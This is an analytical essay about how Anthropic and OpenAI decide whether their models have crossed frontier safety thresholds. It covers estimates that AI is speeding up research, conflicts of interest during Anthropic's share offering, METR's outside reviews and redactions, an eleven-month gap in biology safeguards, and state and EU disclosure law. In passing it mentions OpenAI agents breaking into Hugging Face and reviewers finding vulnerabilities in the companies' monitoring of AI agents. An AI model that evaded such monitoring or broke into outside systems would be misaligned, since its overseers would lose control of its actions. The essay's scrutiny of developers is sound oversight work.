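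Under the same assumptions, if AI makes researchers twice as productive, algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast and overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast. A fourfold gain in productivity makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast. The 12-fold gain in the Slack polls would make it 2.2 times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. For AI to raise the pace to 1.7 times, researchers' productivity would have to rise nearly sixfold.

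Cotra finds it striking that the tenfold estimate is so close to the staff's 12-fold figure. The agreement is only weak evidence, because Cotra started from the conclusion that AI had roughly doubled progress, and the polls counted emoji reactions from people who build the tools and like them. Under different but reasonable assumptions about experiments, the required gain could be several times larger or smaller. It is safer to conclude that reports of huge individual productivity gains are compatible with a company-wide speed-up of less than twofold.

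One of METR's interviews suggests that the gains reach the models through more experiments. People used to skip some because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more. Even an experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may have to wait for a training run, and a researcher still has to decide which result to pursue. METR mostly described people working faster with AI, though staff also mentioned early signs of models working more independently on parts of training.

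### The decision on Mythos 5.2

In the first week of November, Anthropic filed the document that companies must publish before selling shares to the public. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's two documents appeared days later. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then released Claude Mythos 5.2 without declaring the threshold crossed.

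The part of the threshold about replacing all of Anthropic's researchers is not really in dispute. METR (2026) tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. METR did find the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It relied mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on what Anthropic's staff told it.

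Those observations date from 23 September, before METR had finished its deeper investigation, and METR refers readers to the later work for a broader view. The summary in the Mythos 5.2 system card is therefore the earlier and less thorough of METR's two assessments of acceleration, not its final one. METR's pre-release tests also have a limited purpose. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) asked whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, or would do so once staff had the new model. It said it was not checking compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policy.

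The dispute is therefore about pace. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, given METR's findings and the July wording. Mowshowitz was blunter about the Mythos 5.2 system card, heading his discussion of automated research "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's name for this risk. Days earlier, he had called a doubling of the pace "what has been obviously happening". He was surprised only that others, including METR, were surprised, since the Opus 5.5 system card had already included an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

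A defender of Anthropic can point out that METR's central estimate from the index is below two, and that the part due to AI is lower still. Several reasonable choices of baseline lower it further. If the threshold requires evidence that a doubling has happened, the company had grounds to say that this had not yet been shown.

But Anthropic wrote the threshold to cover expected as well as observed acceleration. The trend was rising, and a company that thinks it may imminently reach double the old pace is close to expecting it. Because Anthropic said only "may", it has some room to say it didn't expect a doubling, but not much, particularly since it had already called a doubling plausible as of July in a private report.

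On the public evidence, Cotra's reading is defensible but too confident, and Anthropic's silence is more reassuring than its own estimates justify. The most accurate description would have been that the company could not rule out a crossing. Outsiders tracking how fast AI is improving should record a pace of about 1.9, with a wide range, and give little weight to the absence of a declaration. The difference between 1.9 and 2 hardly matters to anyone planning for the arrival of stronger models, though it determines whether the company makes a formal announcement.

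### Where OpenAI's thresholds would fall

OpenAI's framework would classify the same amount of acceleration differently. OpenAI defines its High threshold as an engineering assistant for every researcher. That would at most double the labour available for research, which on Cotra's assumptions would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. The Critical threshold is far more demanding, since even its pace-based criterion requires progress about five times as fast as in 2024.

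An acceleration of 1.9, mostly due to AI, would therefore put a company well past OpenAI's High threshold, well short of its Critical threshold, and just under Anthropic's threshold. If both companies were speeding up at the same rate and applied their definitions faithfully, OpenAI would announce a crossing long before Anthropic. Outsiders might then conclude that OpenAI was ahead in automating research, when it had only set its first threshold lower.

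OpenAI ruled out High for GPT-5.3-Codex nine months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and that decision concerned a much older model, so it cannot show that OpenAI's research was accelerating less than Anthropic's by the autumn. OpenAI's High threshold also depends on how much a model helps the company's own staff, so new tools or wider use inside the company could lead OpenAI to cross it even if the underlying model did not improve.

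## Conflicts of interest behind announcements

A developer's decision to announce a crossing depends on its own interests as well as the threshold's wording, because it is judging its own product and can gain or lose a great deal from the answer. Some critics think this leads developers to exaggerate danger, because danger makes a model look impressive, while others think developers understate it, because a formal finding is expensive.

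### Two opposed arguments

The argument that developers overstate danger goes like this:

1. People who hear that a model is dangerous infer that it is powerful.
2. Power attracts customers and investors, and it gets a company a hearing from governments.
3. These gains are worth more to the developer than a designation costs.
4. When the evidence is ambiguous, developers lean towards the answer that benefits them.
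5. So developers sometimes declare crossings that the evidence does not support.

The argument that they understate it has the same shape:

1. A designation obliges the developer to add safeguards and may delay a release.
2. It also attracts regulators, critics and lawyers.
3. These costs exceed whatever the developer gains from the publicity.
4. When the evidence is ambiguous, developers lean towards the answer that benefits them.
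5. So developers sometimes fail to declare crossings that the evidence does support.

The arguments contradict each other only about whether a designation brings in more than it costs. That could easily vary by threshold, so each argument may be right about some thresholds.

### Whether warnings attract business

People tend to take warnings that a model is dangerous as a sign that it is powerful. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that alarming system cards are "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example is OpenAI's card for GPT-4, which tells a striking story about the model but omits the human prompts and interventions behind it. DRJ, a trade publication on disaster recovery, accuses Anthropic of leading every release with safety documents instead of benchmark scores, using the warnings to show off the model.

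Journalists can produce this effect even when the developer doesn't exaggerate. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, reported that OpenAI was unsure whether ChatGPT agent could help a novice do severe biological harm, but the headline presented the ability as a fact. Boaz Barak of OpenAI told sceptics that the risk was "very real" and that releasing the model without strong protections would have been deeply irresponsible. He may well be right, but announcing a real risk can also bring a developer good publicity.

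The critics' favourite example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 to about 40 chosen companies, including Amazon, Google and Apple, according to Entrepreneur. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that this was like building a bomb and then announcing, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Two months after the warning, Anthropic released Fable, a version with more guardrails, to the public. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply in the meantime. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* also sympathises with the cynics, but calls Fable very impressive.

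All this is as consistent with a company holding a model back until it had built safeguards as it is with the marketing theory. The valuation doesn't show which explanation is right, because investors would also have paid more for a model that was simply very good. Altman was criticising a competitor, and five months later OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced hacking functions for vetted users. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who described company warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", but AISI's tests did substantiate the claim in this case.

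Customers like powerful models but not the safeguards that come with them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 1 September, the day OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical. Customers had complained about refusals, and Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. That does not look like an attempt to sell fear, and it is a counterexample to DRJ's claim about every release.

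The claim about political influence has less support. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning bending regulation to its own advantage. If Anthropic was attempting this, it had not succeeded by the autumn. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons in which Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology. In June, the government forced the company to withdraw two models. These events make it hard to argue that warnings reliably win favour, though they don't show what Anthropic wanted.

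The suspicion that AI developers announce dangers for publicity predates safety frameworks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI got wide press coverage and gave up little by waiting, because it had no commercial product at the time. Critics called the episode hype. OpenAI may have been sincere, but outsiders couldn't tell, because a company that only wanted attention could have done the same thing and given up just as little.

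### What a declaration costs

The best evidence for understatement comes from Anthropic itself. Under its old policy, a model that reached a high enough threshold would have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause. This gave the company an incentive not to declare the higher thresholds, which could have misled outsiders about the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

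Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has described enormous pressure to conclude that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think it had judged unreasonably. The admission was convenient because it helped justify dropping the commitment to pause. But the incentive follows from the text of the old policy, regardless of why anyone points it out.

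Anthropic's rewritten policy formally requires less of the company when it declares that a threshold was crossed. If a model reaches the threshold for automated research, Anthropic now commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of projects that it says are not hard commitments. This should make an honest declaration easier, but outsiders can also infer less from one. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the risk serious. They think a report in which the company finds the risk unacceptable but still defends the release will not get the same reaction.

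Anthropic might never have sent that signal. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, and the old policy had an escape clause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz mentions that a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause had fallen to about 0%. Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would have worked, because a pause based on ambiguous evidence would have looked like a false alarm.

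Some of a developer's reasons to avoid announcing a crossed threshold have nothing to do with its safety policy. OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. A financial analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay Anthropic's products or limit what it earns from its best models. The risk of lawsuits is a less convincing reason. A designation would help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about a danger, but the underlying test results would also help prove it if the company had kept quiet.

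### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic published the first version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 and first sold shares to the public in November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). A 1% difference in the offer price would have been worth about $813 million, so anything that might move the price mattered a great deal in those weeks.

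Delay had also become more expensive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If a new model would add 5% to that, each week's delay would cost about $64 million in sales. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes that some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand.

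In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises boards to work out how a 90-day delay would affect the business before they approve a launch. A delay of that length would lose Anthropic about $820 million in sales. Sharma worries that a safety team can have the formal right to delay a launch and still lose the argument because nobody has budgeted for the missed revenue.

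Investors bought Anthropic's shares after the company told them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning evidently did not prevent the sale, but that is no evidence that it helped. The State of AI, a news site, argues that talk of existential risk used to carry little risk for Anthropic and became serious once the company made the statement under legal liability. The argument has some merit, but a company selling shares gets into trouble mainly for the risks it leaves out. Its lawyers therefore have a strong reason to list as many as they can, and Anthropic's list ran to more than 90 pages.

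Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of such offerings, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. They are judging by different standards, since the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with the remarks of Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

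A company known for safety also has that reputation to protect. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that shortly before trading began, Nobel and Turing prize winners were among those who signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

The offering gave Anthropic reasons both to emphasize and to play down its progress on automated research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's business depends on models that help to build their successors, and that it will lose to rivals without them. Investors who accept that plan should welcome signs of acceleration, but the same signs would alarm regulators and critics. Whether or not anyone planned it, Anthropic encouraged investors by telling them that it might soon meet its threshold, without then declaring that it had.

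### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists have studied when to believe people who profit from being believed. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant is. In his example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and any other worker is worth 1. Education does not raise productivity, but each unit of it costs a productive worker 0.5 and any other worker 1.

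A costly signal works when imitating it costs more than it brings in. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 on education to earn the extra 1, while a productive worker would spend only 0.75. So only productive workers get the education, and employers can rely on it as a sign of productivity.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things, but becomes vaguer as their interests diverge.

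In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, adapted here, a model's danger is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer knows the level and wants outsiders to react as though it were 0.1 higher. It cannot credibly state an exact number, because outsiders would expect it to add a little. The most it can convey is that the danger is "low" (understood as below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). Outsiders will react to either word as though the danger were the average of that range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the danger is exactly 0.3, the developer wants a reaction of 0.4, which is midway between those averages, so it has no reason to prefer either word.

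If the developer instead wanted outsiders to react as though the danger were 0.1 lower than it is, the dividing line would be 0.7. Outsiders would then learn much more from hearing "high" than "low". If the developer wanted them to react as though the danger were at least 0.25 higher or lower than it is, they would learn nothing from what the developer said.

Declaring that a model has crossed a safety threshold brings a developer publicity but also commits it to action. Let *A* be the value of the publicity to the developer, and *C* the burden of safeguards, delay and unwelcome attention. Let *H* be the losses that the declaration saves the developer if the model really is dangerous, such as damage to its reputation after an attack. The developer benefits from making the declaration about a harmless model if *A* > *C*, and about a dangerous one if *A* + *H* > *C*. If *A* is 3 and *H* is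 10, for example, it benefits when *C* is below 3 for a harmless model and below 13 for a dangerous one.

- At a cost of 1, declaring pays for both models, so a declaration reveals little.
- At a cost of 6, declaring pays only for the dangerous model, so a declaration is strong evidence.
- At a cost of 20, declaring pays for neither, so silence reveals little.

Overstatement should therefore be more common than understatement at thresholds that require little of the developer, and less common at thresholds that require a lot. The numbers are invented, and a real developer is often unsure which kind of model it has. *H* also counts only losses that the developer bears or cares about. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, which suggests that even these losses could be large.

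### Whether the cases fit

The table includes two cases without a designation because they help show what developers do when a warning would hurt their interests or when a framework does not require one.

| Case | Cost to the developer | What it had ready or could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3, May 2025 | Costs that Anthropic later called reasonable | Safeguards it had already decided to use |
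| ChatGPT agent, High in biology, July 2025 | Extra monitoring and refusals | Safeguards in place on launch day |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | A delay to full access for developers | Immediate access for paying ChatGPT users; a programme for vetted security professionals |
| Claude Mythos Preview, no designation, April 2026 | About two months without general release | Restricted access for about 40 companies |
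| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity, September 2026 | Paused internal work, just under four weeks from first notice to release, interruptions to legitimate use | A programme for vetted defenders |
| Anthropic's automated research, no designation, November 2026 | None from a declaration | A share offering in progress |

The 2025 biology designations required little sacrifice from either company, because both had safeguards ready and released their models at once. Anthropic's firmer judgment about Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 required even less, since it came on the day the company promised customers fewer interventions on biology questions. Reducing false alarms doesn't necessarily weaken protection, but customers gave up nothing because of that designation, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would announce a crossed threshold when doing so would hurt its business.

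Even so, there is only modest evidence that developers overstate at these thresholds. Both companies said in 2025 that they were unsure a threshold had been crossed, and both passed up other easy chances to declare a crossing, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4. If developers are biased, the bias probably makes them quicker to announce a doubt and less bothered when outsiders mistake it for a finding.

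OpenAI gave up somewhat more with GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company delayed full access through its programming interface, which lets customers build the model into their own software and run it at scale. But paying ChatGPT users could use the model immediately, and OpenAI offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. A programme for vetted professionals limits misuse and also introduces important customers to a product that others cannot get.

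By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales while competitors were close behind, and nothing in its framework required this. The restricted release brought publicity and influential users, which offset part of the loss. Still, a company that wanted only attention could have gotten most of it by issuing the same warning and selling the model to everyone.

Astra seems at first to be an exception, because OpenAI declared it Critical, the company's most severe level. One explanation is that the designation turned out to be only moderately burdensome, since OpenAI could still release the model within weeks. Silence was also risky so soon after OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Another explanation is that bias depends on ambiguous evidence, and OpenAI's staff could not easily have explained away working exploits.

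The automated research case fits the theory less well than it appears to. Anthropic declined to declare a crossing during its share offering, when a declaration might have drawn scrutiny from regulators and critics. But under its new policy a declaration had few formal consequences, so the theory predicts silence only if that scrutiny would have been damaging, and nobody outside the company can measure that. Anthropic's staff may also have honestly believed that the pace had not doubled. The old policy is better evidence of understatement, because Anthropic itself identified the incentive in that case.

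Half a dozen cases from two companies can't establish a pattern. They are also unrepresentative, since outsiders seldom hear about a crossing that a developer decided not to mention. For now, the theory is most useful for deciding which statements to give less weight. An outsider should be slow to treat a precautionary designation as alarming if it places little burden on the developer, and even slower to be reassured by a developer's silence about a threshold that would be burdensome to cross.

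### Bias without dishonesty

A company's interests can bias an assessment without anyone lying. Suppose an assessment involves five independent judgment calls, such as which tests to count, how much weight to give a staff survey and what to do about missing answers. If each call has a 50% chance of favoring the company, at least four will favor it about 19% of the time. If a slight preference raises the chance on each call to 60%, that figure rises to 34%. An auditor could examine each of these decisions and find nothing unreasonable.

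The history of Anthropic's pause commitment shows how hard it is to tell sincere commitments from self-interested ones. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One employee, Evan Hubinger, had publicly insisted that the conditions for a pause were very clear. After Anthropic dropped the commitment, he said he had meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that they would never move.

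Hubinger may have believed both statements when he made them. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic benefited either way, because people who trusted the commitment were more willing to support the company or work there. Habryka adds that the employees became very rich. Neither point shows that anyone set out to deceive, and an outsider does not need to show it, because a sincere person with a large stake in the answer can judge as unreliably as an insincere one and is usually more persuasive.

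At Anthropic, the people who make the final judgment have such a stake. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are co-founders, and the co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, and Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

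## Independent review and legal duties

The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold often own part of the company that made it, so outsiders have good reason to want an independent check. Developers have begun to give outside evaluators access, largely on the developers' own terms. Governments have begun to require developers to publish their assessments, with penalties for false statements. Outsiders still have to trust much of what developers report.

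### METR's review of the February risk report

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its automated tests had become too easy to settle the matter, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined that survey in detail.

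The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees would have ticked that box whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%, so the result doesn't show whether they thought replacement was very unlikely or almost as likely as not.

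The survey's framing also favoured a reassuring result. Anthropic told employees that the survey would help it rule ASL-4 in or out, and it labelled the table containing the main question as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 still gave a more worrying answer at first. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had lowered their estimates on reflection. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic chose these five because their answers implied more risk, so the follow-up was much more likely to remove worrying answers than to add any.

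Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. The mistake was small, but readers of the public report could not have found it because Anthropic had published only a summary of the results.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the report. It agreed only because of outside evidence, including the model's record over months of public use. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence about Opus 4.6 but weak support for Anthropic's method. Reviewers of an unreleased model would have no record of public use to rely on.

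The review also came late. METR formally began work on 6 March and published the result on 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that neither the risk report's argument nor METR's review covered.

METR wrote a second version of the review to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make, including one about the missing answer, but it recommends the original, which assesses the report as METR received it. So the review did improve the public record. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it neither did so nor redacted any of the review. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which would have made a veto hard to hide.

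### What METR saw in the autumn, and what it could publish

METR's next reviews varied widely in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic again had a veto and did not use it.

METR had far more information for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, the work included some 15 interviews and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. METR could afford to work without a fee because it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

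Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the arrangement "employee-like access" and names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team received company equipment and office space.

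METR saw training metrics, computing budgets, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa notes that METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests. METR therefore interpreted Anthropic's measurements more than it made its own. If Anthropic had scored an internal model incorrectly, the error could have carried over into METR's estimate.

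METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The findings did depend significantly on it, and METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. That phrase refers only to the most informative evidence, not to everything METR saw, and METR gave no percentage.

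The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. METR published an analysis of benchmark scores, so readers can partly check its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and several people have already argued over the analysis's assumptions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding may matter more to a funder or government making plans. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to rely much more on METR's judgment.

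How much that matters depends on whether experts agree on how to read the evidence. A financial auditor can confirm a company's bank balance without publishing the statements, because accountants have settled rules for counting money. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that research on the risk of losing control of AI has no such rules, and that companies do not make standardised claims an auditor could verify. She concludes that the field cannot develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. METR's experience supports her argument, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

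Anthropic says it withheld the details because they could help other developers move faster. If faster AI research is itself the danger, publishing them could increase the risk. But they are also commercially valuable, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the secrecy serves safety. Showing the evidence to several reviewers with different assumptions would avoid some of the harm of publication and reduce the reliance on one team. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting METR's report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

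Wide access without independence has limits too. Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, review part of the August risk report using internal documents, messages and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The review, which took 24 minutes, called the section candid and largely faithful but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, which is to its credit, but outsiders can hardly treat a company's own product as an independent check on the company.

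### When Anthropic has to invite a reviewer

Under the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that Anthropic determines could compress two years of AI progress into one. A public version is significantly redacted if the redactions prevent readers from meaningfully judging whether they agree with the report's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

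In all other cases the company promises only to "work toward" regular outside review. Review is therefore compulsory only after Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the line, which is the conclusion an outsider would most want to check. If the company decides that it has not crossed the line, it can leave that decision unreviewed. Anthropic sometimes invites scrutiny it isn't obliged to accept, as METR's work in the autumn shows, but it can stop doing so.

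The redaction condition also has a gap, because a company can leave readers just as poorly informed by summarising a document as by redacting it. METR found no specific redactions to assess in the February section on automated research, yet that section relied heavily on private evidence, including the staff survey.

When the policy requires a review, the terms are better than those METR had in the spring. The reviewer receives the report with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must protect confidential information but can publish anything else, including criticism of Anthropic's redactions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on working with AI developers.

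Anthropic also promises to have a third party review, about once a year, whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That review does not cover whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk were right. By August the trust had gained the power to demand an outside audit of a risk report, but The Next Web reported that the trust had not used it.

### Checking a capability is different from checking safeguards

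An evaluator can confirm that a model has a capability by watching it succeed, as outside testers did with GPT-6 Astra's hacking. Blocking one attempt doesn't show that safeguards work, because they have to withstand every serious attempt to bypass them, wherever people can access the model, both during the evaluation and after it ends.

| Developer's claim | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
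|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous ability | Results such as a working exploit, if they get access | Tests on unreleased models that the developer does not share |
| The model lacks the ability | Whether they can find a counterexample | That the developer's testers tried hard enough |
| AI has not doubled the pace of research | Published benchmark scores | Internal data and its interpretation |
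| The safeguards work | Whether they can defeat them in the public product | Protection of internal tools, contractors' accounts and other private routes |

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave an example of the last problem. The Next Web reports that from May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3, until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges over those eleven months.

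A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing alerted the people who might have noticed. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out someone seeking help with a known biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that such a person could probably have got a job testing its models.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic ran another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, over everything people had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from contractors whose job was to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This finding is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous material, since staff would not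 have read a conversation it missed.

Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short, but it still changed its February assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". More worryingly, Anthropic admitted that finding this gap made it more likely that similar problems exist. Because it missed this one for eleven months, it has to be less confident that it would have noticed others.

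The disclosure shows that Anthropic's announcement of its new protections gave outsiders too favourable an impression of them, apparently without Anthropic knowing. It doesn't bear on whether Claude Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon. METR's review of the February report could not have corrected the impression, because METR had not reviewed the biology sections. Even a biology reviewer working only from the report would have struggled to correct it, because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk when writing the report.

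Finding a gap like this requires someone to examine the systems directly. METR has done some of this work on a different safeguard, the monitoring of AI agents inside the companies. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, also in three weeks. Outsiders should expect a competent search to find problems, and they can learn more from how serious the problems are and how quickly the developer fixes them than from the fact that some were found.

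An outsider who marks Anthropic down for this disclosure should remember that competitors that disclose nothing may also have gaps. The August report moderately reassured Mowshowitz because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He says his view depends on the company not having left out the worst.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

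New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The duties below matter most for threshold announcements.

| Rules | What developers must publish or report | Maximum penalty | What developers decide for themselves |
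|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework and risk summaries to the public; critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Thresholds, tests and whether a model has crossed a threshold |
| RAISE Act | Safety protocols to the public; safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Much the same, with a new state office to assess developers |
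| EU Code of Practice | Framework and detailed model reports to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed to address the risks | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Risk levels and whether a risk is acceptable, although outside evaluators must normally test the model too |

These rules require a developer to explain how it judges danger and, in California, to do what it said it would. None of them sets a common threshold for biological weapons, hacking or automated research. A company with a demanding framework can therefore break the law through conduct that would be lawful for a company with a vague one, which gives lawyers a reason to make the next framework vaguer.

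The rules on false statements have a similar limit. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The law therefore does much less about safeguards that a developer wrongly believes are working than about lies. If Anthropic did not know about the gap in its biology protections, its "very low" rating in February would probably qualify for the exemption. The gap would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident either, because Anthropic found no resulting harm.

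A Californian fine would hurt a company with Anthropic's revenue mainly through bad publicity and legal costs, because at its third-quarter rate Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, and it can apply when a developer gives regulators incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

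European officials may also know more than the public, because the Code requires developers to explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, in more detail than the published summaries provide. This can reassure outsiders somewhat, but regulators may have received a report without testing its claims or agreeing with them.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed going further in the United States. It wants developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, in addition to a framework and system cards, and says that transparency alone is "not sufficient" for advanced AI. Regular reports would help because a company's most capable model may be one it never releases, and release-day documents would not cover that model.

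### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

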